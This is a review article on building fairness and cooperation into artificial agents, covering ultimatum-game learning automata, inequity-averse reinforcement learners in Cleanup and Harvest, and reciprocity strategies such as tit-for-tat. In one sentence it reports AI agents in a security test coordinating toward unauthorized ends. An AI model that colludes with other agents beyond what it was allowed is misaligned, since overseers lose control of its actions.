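Much research on the evolution of cooperation asks why humans did not evolve to defect in prisoner's dilemmas. Akdeniz and van Veelen think it is more informative to ask why people do not play the subgame-perfect equilibrium in games where one player moves after the other. Many models of the prisoner's dilemma explain why people might help others at a cost to themselves, but not why a responder would refuse an offer when refusing hurts both players.

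Akdeniz and van Veelen explain this behavior by the benefits of commitment. A responder who is certain to refuse less than half gets better offers than one who will take anything. Commitment can also make people more honest, as in the trust game. Suppose one player has 3 euros and can send them to another, who receives double and decides how much to return. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a selfish sender keeps the 3 euros. If the receiver is sure to return 4, the sender ends up with 4 instead of 3 and the receiver with 2 instead of nothing. Anger and guilt may have evolved because they make people keep such commitments even when they would gain by breaking them.

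The main difficulty is that people who only appeared committed would do even better than those who really were, because they would receive the good offers without losing anything by refusing bad ones. Akdeniz and van Veelen set this problem aside and argue from how people actually behave.

Sequential games also have a practical advantage as tests, because the second player does not have to guess what the first will do. When Healy turned simultaneous games into sequential ones, far fewer choices conflicted with the players' stated preferences.

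Responders' willingness to refuse low offers is consistent with Nash equilibrium, which allows any division of the money even between selfish players. It contradicts subgame perfection only if the responders who refuse actually prefer a small share to nothing.

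## Why did designers of artificial agents turn to human play?

An artificial agent is a program that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal, and a multi-agent system is a group of interacting agents. Designers of these systems usually made each agent a selfish player. But a responder who refuses a low offer leaves the proposer with nothing, even if the proposer is a computer program. In the 2000s, some designers began to use the findings about people instead.

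### The argument from human fairness

*Artificial agents learning human fairness* (De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) gave two reasons for modelling agents on human play. First, many systems bargain with people or on their behalf, or divide resources among them. People expect fair treatment, so a selfish agent may fail at its task. Second, selfish agents can do badly even among themselves, as they do in the public goods game.

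De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck's *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, a longer review from the same year, adds the traveler's dilemma. Two travelers each report the value of lost luggage, up to $100. Both receive the lower figure, but whoever reported it gets $2 extra and the other gets $2 less. If one reports $100, the other earns $101 by reporting $99. The first would then do better with $98, and so on down to $2, which is all two selfish players earn. People usually report close to the maximum and earn $90 or more.

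Economists had already described human fairness in formulas, so de Jong and colleagues proposed building these formulas into agents.

However, the two reasons support different designs. An agent that bargains with people has to know what they will accept, but it need not dislike inequality, since even an entirely selfish program would make high offers to people who refuse low ones. Some concern for others can help agents that deal only with one another, though it doesn't have to be the human kind. The ultimatum game supports only the argument about human partners, because two selfish agents would already divide the whole 100.

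Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, warned that researchers often confused different aims. Descriptive researchers study how people or animals learn, and succeed if their models match actual behavior. Prescriptive researchers study how agents should learn, and succeed if the agents get good results. They may design a whole team of agents that share one payoff, or a single agent that must earn as much as it can among others with their own goals. Shoham and colleagues also identified two other, more theoretical aims, computing equilibria and finding which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another.

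De Jong and colleagues used a model that describes human behavior to prescribe how artificial agents should behave. For that purpose, the model has to fit human behavior, and agents that use it should also do better than agents that don't.

### What the agents learned

In the system that de Jong and colleagues built, each agent learns how much of 100 units to demand. It does this with a learning automaton, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent finds out by trial and error which actions bring more reward. The automaton keeps a bell-shaped distribution of possible demands, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In each round it tries two demands, the mean itself and a random draw *x*, and compares their utilities. It then changes the mean by

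λ × [*u*(*x*) − *u*(μ)]/σ × (*x* − μ)/σ,

where λ, set at 0.05, controls the speed of learning. The mean moves toward *x* if *x* did better and away from it if *x* did worse. The automaton also adjusts σ, which shrinks as the demands settle.

The utilities come from Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion formula, with an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.3 for every agent. Suppose a proposer has a mean demand of 60 and a σ of 5, and draws a demand of 64. If the responder would accept either division, keeping 60 is worth 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 54 and keeping 64 is worth 64 − 0.3 × 28 = 55.6. The mean then rises by 0.05 × (1.6/5) × (4/5), or about 0.013. The agents took many such steps over 10,000 rounds.

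An agent rejects any division that gives it a utility below zero, and then everyone gets nothing. With two agents, this rules out offers below 27.3. De Jong and colleagues extended the game to *n* agents, who take portions one after another until the last gets whatever remains. Let the worst-off agent receive *x* out of a total of *R*. The others are ahead of it by *R* − *nx* in all, and the formula divides this by *n* − 1. The agent therefore accepts if

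*x* − α(*R* − *nx*)/(*n* − 1) ≥ 0,

which means that *x* must be at least

α*R*/(α*n* + *n* − 1).

For three agents this is 0.6/3.8, or about 0.158 of the total. The table shows the average result of 1,000 runs for each group size.

| Agents | Least the worst-off agent accepts | Division the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.3 | 72.3 and 27.7 |
| 3 | 15.8 | 41, 41 and 18 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 29, 29, 29 and 13 |
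| 10 | 4.0 | about 10.5 each, and 6.7 for the last |

The agents found an acceptable division in every run and kept to it. When the responder could not refuse, the proposer took everything, but with a β of 0.7 it gave away half, as the formula predicts.

The automata needed help to learn this. A demand slightly above the limit makes utility drop to zero, which sometimes shifted the mean by as much as a million, so de Jong and colleagues capped the size of each step. They also added a rule that lowers the demand when the responder refuses both demands, because the automaton otherwise had nothing to learn from.

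The agents matched the formula more closely than they matched people, although De Jong and colleagues call these solutions "human". Human proposers offer about 40 per cent on average, while the agents offered 28 per cent. For responders to reject anything below 40 per cent, α would have to be 2, far above the average of 0.47 in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis. The formula comes closer to human offers when α and β vary across the population, but these agents all had the same values.

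The first two agents raised their demands at about the same pace until the third reached its limit. After that, neither could take more unless the other took less. Their equal shares of 41 therefore aren't evidence that they preferred equality either.

De Jong and colleagues also tried the Nash bargaining game, in which all agents claim a share at the same time and get nothing if the claims add up to more than 100. Two agents ended with about 48 each, close to the even split that people usually choose. Groups of three, four and ten agents settled near equal shares in at least 93 per cent of runs, even when they could not reject an unequal division, because an agent that claims too much already risks getting nothing.

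### Learning from examples and from punishment

A second system, described in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2008), used examples instead of the formula. Up to 10,000 agents played ultimatum games over 10 units with their neighbors in a network, taking either role at random. Each learning agent used a single number as both its offer and the least it would accept. Other agents did not learn but stood in for people, always offering 4.5 and refusing anything less.

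When a third of the agents were such examples, the learners moved only part of the way toward 4.5, and about 60 per cent of games ended in agreement. When agents could drop a neighbor who offered too little and connect to one of that neighbor's neighbors instead, the learners reached 4.5 and agreement rose above 80 per cent, similar to the 80 to 90 per cent among people. With this option, the average reached 4.5 even when only 10 per cent of the agents were examples.

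Without any examples, offers fell to the lowest possible amount. De Jong and colleagues attribute this to the learning method, in which agents lower their numbers more easily than they raise them. Sharing information about other agents' past offers made no significant difference. Letting agents decline to play made things worse, because they avoided the partners they could have learned from.

Human fairness enters this system only through the figure of 4.5, which the designers put in by hand. Since the roles are random, agents who all share the same number earn an average of 5 per game, whatever that number is. The experiment therefore shows how a norm can spread through a population of agents, but gives no reason to prefer one norm to another.

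In *Human-inspired computational fairness*, De Jong and Tuyls (2010) combined these ideas in a general design. Each agent decides whether an outcome is fair to it, whether to pay to punish another agent, and whether to deal with that agent again. They applied the design to a public goods game for pairs, in which each agent had 10 units and received 0.75 for every unit that either contributed. An agent that contributed less than its partner risked a penalty of 3, and the chance of a penalty rose by 10 percentage points for each unit of difference. Contributing one unit less than its partner therefore saved an agent 0.25 but cost it 0.3 on average in penalties.

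With these numbers, even a selfish learner gains by matching a more generous partner. A third of the agents always contributed everything, a third started at about 7 and a third started at zero. The average contribution rose to about 9, and it rose higher when agents could change partners. Without the permanent contributors, the agents settled at about 7.

De Jong and Tuyls's agents followed a fixed rule that punished only the lower contributor. People punish less reliably, and some also punish high contributors. The agents did not have to learn whether punishing was worth the cost, because the design assumed they would bear it.

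### Which human traits should agents copy?

How people behave does not determine how agents ought to behave. De Jong and colleagues accept this in practice by excluding some preferences that people might have. They require β to be at least zero, since an agent with a negative β would be "striving for inequity". Yet some people do try to earn more than others, as a few participants at Lausanne said they had. People also take revenge and favor members of their own group. A designer who copies inequity aversion but not spite has already decided what good behavior is, and needs to justify that decision by something other than how people behave.

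Designers who appeal to human expectations must also decide whose expectations count. Average offers in the ultimatum game differ widely between societies. An agent could learn the norms of the one community it serves, but if it bargains between two communities with different norms, it cannot satisfy both just by copying people.

More recent proposals have the same difficulty. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on the calculated best choices of two imaginary players in a prisoner's dilemma. *Homo economicus* is selfish, while *homo moralis* also considers what it would earn if its opponent acted as it does. Such training can give a model either character, but it can't determine which is better.

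The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) describes a project by the psychologists Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna that uses human cooperation as a guide, because people cooperate among millions of strangers and the successes and failures of human societies have left evidence to study. Agents that reason about norms as people do may also be easier to predict and trust. But the same sanctions that sustain cooperation can enforce harmful customs, so Levine and Muthukrishna plan to draw possible designs from human behavior and choose between them by judging the agents' norms against explicit standards of fairness. One candidate is contractualism, which ties right and wrong to what the people affected could agree to.

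### Changing the game instead

A designer who controls every agent may not need to make them fair-minded, because rewarding each one with the group's total earnings is enough to make them cooperate. In the public goods game with four players, where each contributed token returns 0.4 to every player, a token adds 1 to the total if its owner keeps it and 1.6 if its owner contributes it, so contributing everything becomes each agent's dominant strategy.

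De Jong and Tuyls give four reasons for preferring human-like sanctions:

- Outsiders may bring in agents that ignore the group's welfare.
- The best joint plan may be too hard to compute.
- There are many measures of group welfare to choose from. Maximizing the total is one, and maximizing the product of everyone's earnings, which also favors equality, is another.
- Choosing a measure does not tell an agent how to act, whereas a penalty gives even a simple learner a reason to change.

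The point about outsiders is the strongest, because a designer cannot change the goals of somebody else's agent. The problem of choosing a measure also affects their own approach, which requires choosing α, β and the size of the penalty.

Changing the rules can work with outsiders too. Economists call this mechanism design, which means writing the rules so that selfish players produce the result the designer wants. In the same public goods game, a fine of more than 0.6 for each token withheld would make selfish players contribute everything. De Jong and Tuyls's punishers are agents that in effect impose a fine on other agents.

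Good intentions may also not be enough if a group is badly organized. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had language models write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model worked either alone or in a team of nine copies, with one as project manager. Programs written by teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview detected a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than those written by a single copy. The gap was much smaller for two of the other four models.

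The agents in each team shared a goal, but they tended to keep to their own parts of the work and leave problems elsewhere alone. Having them review one another's work did not reliably help. Results returned to the single-agent level when one agent was responsible for the whole program's safety and the manager first wrote a safety specification. The researchers changed the agents' roles and instructions without retraining the model.

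### The case for cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a broader research program to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues argued that AI research had concentrated too much on games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such pure conflict is rare. Two players who each have two options and rank the four outcomes can face 144 distinct games, and the great majority of these contain some common interest.

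De Jong and colleagues try to make agents' basic preferences fairer, whereas Dafoe and colleagues take those preferences as given and focus on what agents need in order to cooperate. Agents need to understand one another, communicate, make believable commitments, and have institutions that support cooperation. For example, a driver may let another car into the lane only if that car won't stay there, so both gain if it can commit to moving on. *CooperBench* (2026) also attributes human cooperation to social intelligence, and reports that AI agents working together did much worse than one agent with the same total workload.

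Dafoe and colleagues support the argument for studying human behavior where machines deal with people. They note that self-driving cars that handled other autonomous vehicles well struggled with human drivers who edged forward at intersections. But the researchers expect cooperation between machines to work differently, because machines can exchange more information and may follow principles of rational choice more closely.

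They also warn that cooperation can harm outsiders. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the two players who "cooperate" are bank robbers keeping silent. Companies cooperate when they fix prices. An agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test coordinated toward ends that nobody had authorized.

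Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless suggest that widespread improvements in the ability to cooperate will usually do more good than harm. They reason that gains from cooperation add up, while improvements in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone has them. This is plausible if the abilities are widespread, but the argument is weaker for customers who face a cartel of pricing agents and have no comparable agents of their own.

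Törnberg argues for designing the institutions in which agents interact as well as the agents, but cautions that principles from human institutions may not apply to artificial agents. Reputation, for instance, depends on lasting identities, but an operator can copy or replace an agent. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) add that the same cooperative behavior can have different causes. An agent may help a copy of itself because it values the copy's success, or only because the two have the same goal. If their interests later diverge, the first kind of agent should keep helping and the second should stop.

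## How is concern for others built into an agent's reward?

De Jong and colleagues' agents made one decision per round, and a formula could score the result immediately. An agent that moves around a simulated world takes hundreds of small steps, few of which are cooperative or selfish in themselves, and agents receive their rewards at different times. Since 2017, researchers have adapted the economists' formulas to such worlds, mostly through an intrinsic reward, which the designer adds to the reward from the environment.

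### Cooperation as a skill

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that cooperation is a property of an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, not of any single action. They built two games to show why this matters. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits temporarily remove an agent, which gives the shooter no direct reward but leaves it alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture gives a larger reward if both are nearby.

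Nobody can write down the payoffs from cooperating and defecting in these games beforehand, so Leibo and colleagues measured them. For Gathering, they trained some agents with plentiful apples, which produced peaceful policies, and others with scarce apples, which produced aggressive ones. They paired the trained agents in every combination and averaged the earnings to get a two-by-two payoff table. If the table has the structure of a social dilemma, the game is a sequential social dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating whether the other player cooperates or defects. Their definition is looser, requiring this in at least one of those cases.

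Both games can produce the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma, but agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. The extra capacity helped agents with the harder policy in each game, and a payoff table can't represent that difference in difficulty.

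In both of these games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. This is surprising because selfish players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if they give enough weight to the future. In Gathering, the patient agents probably defected more because removing a rival benefits them only later.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Most later work follows the pattern of Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They put five agents in each of two games that last 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15-square window around itself and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it eats.

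- **Cleanup** is a public goods game. Apples grow in a field, but only if a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste keeps building up, and at the start there is too much for any apples to grow. An agent that leaves the field to clean earns nothing for it, while the new apples go to whoever is in the field.
- **Harvest** is about restraint. An eaten apple can grow back only if other apples remain nearby. The chance per step is 5 per cent with three or more neighboring apples, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none. On average an apple therefore returns after 20 steps in a dense patch and after 200 beside a single neighbor, and a patch that the agents have stripped never recovers.

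In both games an agent can also fine another with a beam, which takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. The punisher gives up far less relative to the target's loss than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, where each unit spent took three from the target.

Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves failed in both games. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that Cleanup has the same dilemma structure for groups of people as for learning agents.

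### Guilt and envy as rewards

Hughes and colleagues started from Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which penalizes a player for being behind others (with weight α) or ahead of them (with weight β). They informally call these penalties envy and guilt. The formula would make little sense if it were applied to the rewards of a single step. When two agents both earn zero on the current step, one that ate an apple a moment ago would count as equal to one that has eaten nothing all day.

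Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent *j* a running score, or trace, that rises with every reward and then fades:

*e*ⱼ(now) = *d* × *e*ⱼ(one step ago) + *r*ⱼ(now),

where *r*ⱼ is the reward from the environment and *d* is slightly below 1. The reward that agent *i* learns from is

*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, 0),

where *N* is the number of agents and both sums run over all the others. (The second penalty has a slip in its indices in the original paper, which later papers correct.) Each agent can see everybody's trace at every step.

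Suppose an agent with an α of 5 and no guilt trails one of the other four by 10 and is level with the rest. It loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 on every step until the gap closes. Fining the leader takes 1 from the agent and 50 from the leader, so the agent now trails only the other three, by 1 each. Its penalty drops to 5/4 × 3 = 3.75 per step, which gives it an incentive to learn to punish even though the formula has no term for punishment.

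Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. They did not fit these values to people. In Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, the average human estimates are an α of 0.47 and a β of 0.33. The two sets are not on the same scale, because the human values apply once to a final payoff, whereas the agents' penalty applies on every step for as long as the trace lasts. In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, traces fade by 2.5 per cent per step. At that rate, an agent with a β of 0.05 that eats one apple while already ahead of everyone loses 0.05 at first and, unless the others catch up, 0.05/0.025 = 2 in total, which is twice the reward for the apple. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, this corresponds to a β well above 1, which they ruled out as implausible for people.

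The ratio of α to β is easier to compare between agents and people than the weights themselves, because it does not depend on how fast traces fade. The agents' α is a hundred times their β, while the average human α is about 1.4 times β. The agents' reward takes its form from a theory of people's preferences, but the agents' success is not evidence that people have those preferences.

### Which aversion helped, and where

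In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned far more than groups of selfish agents. Typically two of the five did most of the cleaning. Guilt helps because cleaning lets others eat, which narrows an agent's lead over them. But most of the group had to be guilty for this to work. Envy didn't help at all, because an envious agent can fine a free rider, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

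The results in Harvest were nearly the reverse. Guilt improved cooperation only a little, because an agent may be ahead just because of where the apples are, not because it is overharvesting. Envy improved cooperation a lot, even when only one agent in five was envious. The envious agent fined others just as they pulled ahead by overharvesting, and they learned restraint. However, the group lost a very large share of its gains to the fines. Alsobay and colleagues found a milder version of this tradeoff in people. Contributions rose with punishment, but earnings fell on average.

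Hughes and colleagues think the extra rewards also help agents learn which actions matter, which is known as the credit assignment problem. The harm from stripping a patch of apples appears hundreds of steps later, when a learning algorithm can hardly trace it to its cause. A penalty for guilt or envy arrives almost at once. When they tested the same penalties with a delay, the benefit disappeared in both games. Making an agent value equality therefore works only if the penalty comes soon after the behavior it is meant to change, a condition that the economists' theory does not include.

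In a simple version of the dictator game, an agent could press a button to send its remaining apples to another room. Selfish agents never pressed it, but guilty agents often did, even though pressing it could only leave them with fewer apples.

### Giving weight to others' earnings

A simpler design leaves out comparisons and adds the other agents' rewards to the agent's own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used

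utility = (1 − *w*) × own reward + *w* × partner's reward,

where *w* is 0 for a selfish agent and 0.5 for one that values both equally. They tested it in stag hunts, where two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. Hunting together pays the most, but hunting alone is costly, and foraging is safe. Both hunting and both foraging are Nash equilibria, so the problem is one of trust more than temptation.

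If each player gets 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −2 for hunting alone, a selfish player hunts only if the chance that its partner will hunt is at least 75 per cent. If the player weights its own and its partner's payoffs equally (*w* = 0.5), hunting alone and foraging while the partner hunts alone are both worth (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5, and the required chance falls to 37.5 per cent. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that the range of beliefs that leads to joint hunting grows with either player's *w*, and that if one player's *w* is high enough, learning ends in joint hunting. A designer who controls only one agent can therefore raise that agent's own earnings by making it care about its partner.

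This advantage shrank in larger groups. Making the central agent prosocial helped a lot in a star-shaped network, but making one agent prosocial had little effect when all five were connected to one another. In a game where the lowest effort by any agent determined the result, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

The concern needed for cooperation depends on the game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures it by the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, dividing the rest among the others, while all still prefer to cooperate. In a four-player public goods game where each contributed token returns 0.4 to every player, if each keeps a share *s* of their own reward, contributing a token changes the giver's reward by −0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*), or 0.4 − *s*. The players can therefore keep up to 40 per cent, more than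 the 25 per cent they would keep if they pooled all rewards equally.

Pooling all rewards aligns the agents' goals but makes learning harder in long games. According to *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for such agents, a common reward makes it hard to tell which actions contributed to it and lets lazy agents benefit from the others' work. Some sharing was still necessary for good results in all the environments it tested.

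### Who does the work?

A group of agents can earn a high total reward while dividing the work very unequally. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents a social value orientation, a measure from social psychology of how a person likes to divide rewards. They expressed it as an angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 0° the agent gets all the reward, at 45° it gets the same as the others' average, and at 90° it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to the gap between the actual angle and the target.

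McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the average total reward in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same amount.

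| Targets | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists earned a lot but divided it unequally. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but someone had to eat them, so a few agents specialized in eating while the rest worked. Agents with a target of 45° barely cleaned, perhaps because the angle measures only how rewards are divided and so doesn't favor high earnings for everyone over low ones.

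McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the success of the mixed populations. The evidence is weak, because they trained no uniform population at 75° to compare them with. At 45°, where the averages match, the mixed populations did only slightly better, and results varied too much between runs for the difference to mean much. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets seemed to help in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but made no significant difference in Cleanup. The good results at 75° may come mainly from targets that are generous without being entirely selfless.

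Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both concerns into one formula:

utility = (*a* × own^ρ + (1 − *a*) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here *a* is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ controls how much inequality matters. If *a* is 0.5 and ρ is 1, returns of 10 and 0 are worth 5, the same as returns of 5 and 5. If ρ is 0.5, the unequal division is worth only 2.5. The formula uses future returns, so an agent that is cleaning now gets credit for the apples it will eat later.

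With this formula, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs of a two-agent version of Cleanup in which cleaning failed half the time. They did so in two runs with inequity aversion, and in none when both were selfish or both maximized the total. Wei and colleagues then varied the two parameters. More weight on the other's return made the agents clean more in total, while more concern for equality spread the same amount of cleaning more evenly. With extreme altruism, equality collapsed, as it had in McKee's populations. The Cleanup results are clear, but with only two agents it is hard for either to avoid the work. The Harvest comparison used only one random seed per method.

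*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) pursues the same goal by changing how agents update their policies. It reports that all four agents earned fairly similar returns in a Cleanup game where two started near the apples and two near the waste.

### Preferences that evolve

A designer who doesn't know which preference suits a game can let a program search for one. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) replaced the formula with a small neural network that turned every agent's traces into an intrinsic reward. Agents learned their policies using this reward, and an evolutionary process copied and altered the more successful reward networks.

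When each agent had its own reward network and selection favored the agents that earned most, the networks evolved to reward selfish behavior. These agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without such a network, and only moderately better in Harvest. Grouping cooperative agents together solved the problem, and so did giving all five players the same reward network and selecting it by the group's total earnings. The second method matched the performance of Hughes and colleagues' formula, even with randomly chosen partners.

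Different networks evolved for the two games. In Cleanup it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding, while the Harvest network was more complex, perhaps because it had to respond to overharvesting. This fits the earlier finding that guilt suits one game and envy the other, and it counts against the idea that one amount of concern is right for all dilemmas. Wang and colleagues obtained concern for others by selecting for the group's success or by protecting cooperators from selfish partners, so their method doesn't show it arising from self-interest.

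### Unequal agents and hidden rewards

All these agents compare raw rewards, which can mislead them if some earn more than others for the same conduct. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the example of two prisoners, one of whom serves five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If this prisoner confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor serves five years and the other serves three, so the betrayer looks like the one who was treated unfairly.

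Demir and colleagues ran Harvest with five agents that earned 0.5 per apple and five that earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners were penalized so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving. With a social value orientation, they aimed their beams at the high earners, since this reduced the gap. Demir and colleagues then rescaled each agent's trace between the lowest and highest values it had reached so far, and both kinds of agent cooperated more. The drawback is that rescaling compares an agent only with its own past, so an agent that the others have always kept from the apples can still score as high as any other.

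Outside a simulation, agents rarely know one another's rewards. In Demir and colleagues' system, agents that can see each other exchange estimates of how everyone is doing. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need these messages. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies this model to what another agent sees and does to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. It needs the other agents' observations and actions during training, but never their rewards.

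In Cleanup with five agents, these estimates worked about as well as the true rewards, and for inequity aversion they worked better. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the difference to the traces, which count only past rewards. A cleaner therefore looks badly off beside an agent that has just eaten, even when its work will soon bring it apples too. When they gave Hughes-style agents the true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating. Their own version adds an estimate of what each agent can expect to earn next. With this addition, every agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The group ate about 12 per cent fewer apples than the most productive group, which ate 1,530. In that group the agents valued one another's true rewards, the poorest agent earned nothing, and two agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning.

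The method also has limits. In a seven-agent version of Harvest, agents that valued others' true rewards produced more than any that relied on estimates. When agents could see only part of the map, the estimate of future earnings became misleading and inequity aversion broke down. Hughes-style agents scored far below zero in this version of Harvest because they fired at one another or almost stopped harvesting. This shows that the benefit of envy is fragile, but it doesn't contradict the 2018 result, because Mohamed and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and a larger group.

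### Selfish partners

Most of these experiments give every agent the same concern for others, or draw all the agents from one designed population. A designer who controls only some of the agents faces a harder problem. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with a *w* of 0.5 values cooperating with a defector at (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 and defecting at 1. It therefore keeps cooperating, earning 0 in every round while a selfish partner earns 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge this risk. Their favorable result concerns stag hunts, where a partner that learns will come to prefer cooperation out of self-interest.

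Hughes and colleagues likewise describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", which is why nearly the whole group had to be guilty in Cleanup. Envious agents are harder to exploit because they retaliate, but they respond to being behind, so they will fine a lucky agent as readily as a greedy one. For true social dilemmas, Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend considering agents that cooperate only if their partners do.

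## Can agents learn to reciprocate?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can reciprocate just by copying its partner's last move. In longer games, a single move rarely shows whether the partner is cooperating, so the agent needs another way to tell.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for playing it repeatedly. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the program with the highest total score won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points per game. It also won the second tournament, which had 62 entrants. *More Effective Choice in the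 Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) notes that these entrants knew the first tournament's results and could take them into account. They did not know how long each game would last.

Axelrod gave four reasons for tit for tat's success: it is nice (it never defects first), it retaliates, it forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again, and its behavior is clear enough for a partner to adapt to. It can never outscore its partner in a game, but it earned about 600 points with each of the other nice programs. The eight nice programs took the top eight places in the first tournament.

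Tit-for-tat's victory depended partly on the rules. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) used the scores from the first tournament to work out what would have happened if three groups of five programs had each sent a winner to a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of the time, while two other programs won 30 and 25 per cent. This only partly weakens the case for reciprocity, because the eight nice programs together won 99.7 per cent of the time. The scores also suggest that the two more successful programs defected in the last two rounds, so that a tit-for-tat partner lost 5 points out of 600. They could do this because the number of rounds was known in advance.

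Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the tournament 25,000 times with the surviving programs. The winner varied because some programs choose partly at random. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. The field favored tit-for-tat, since programs cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds on average. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other programs, tit-for-tat fell out of the top 16.

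### Judging a partner by what it gains

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to games with many small steps. Their agent works as follows:

1. Before the game, it learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. Rewarding both copies with their combined earnings produces a cooperative policy, and rewarding each with its own earnings produces a selfish one.
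2. It starts the game with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner does something this policy would not have done, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times, both with the partner's actual move and with the cooperative one.
3. The difference in the partner's average earnings is the partner's gain from deviating. The agent adds up these gains.
4. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

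They tested it in Coins, a game where two players collect colored coins on a small board. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, that player loses 2 points. The table compares four strategies by average points per game. The third column compares the agent's result against a defector with what it would have earned by defecting too. The last column shows how much more a partner earns by always cooperating with the agent than by always defecting.

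| Agent's strategy | Earnings with its own kind | Result against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent | 63 | −16 | 33 |

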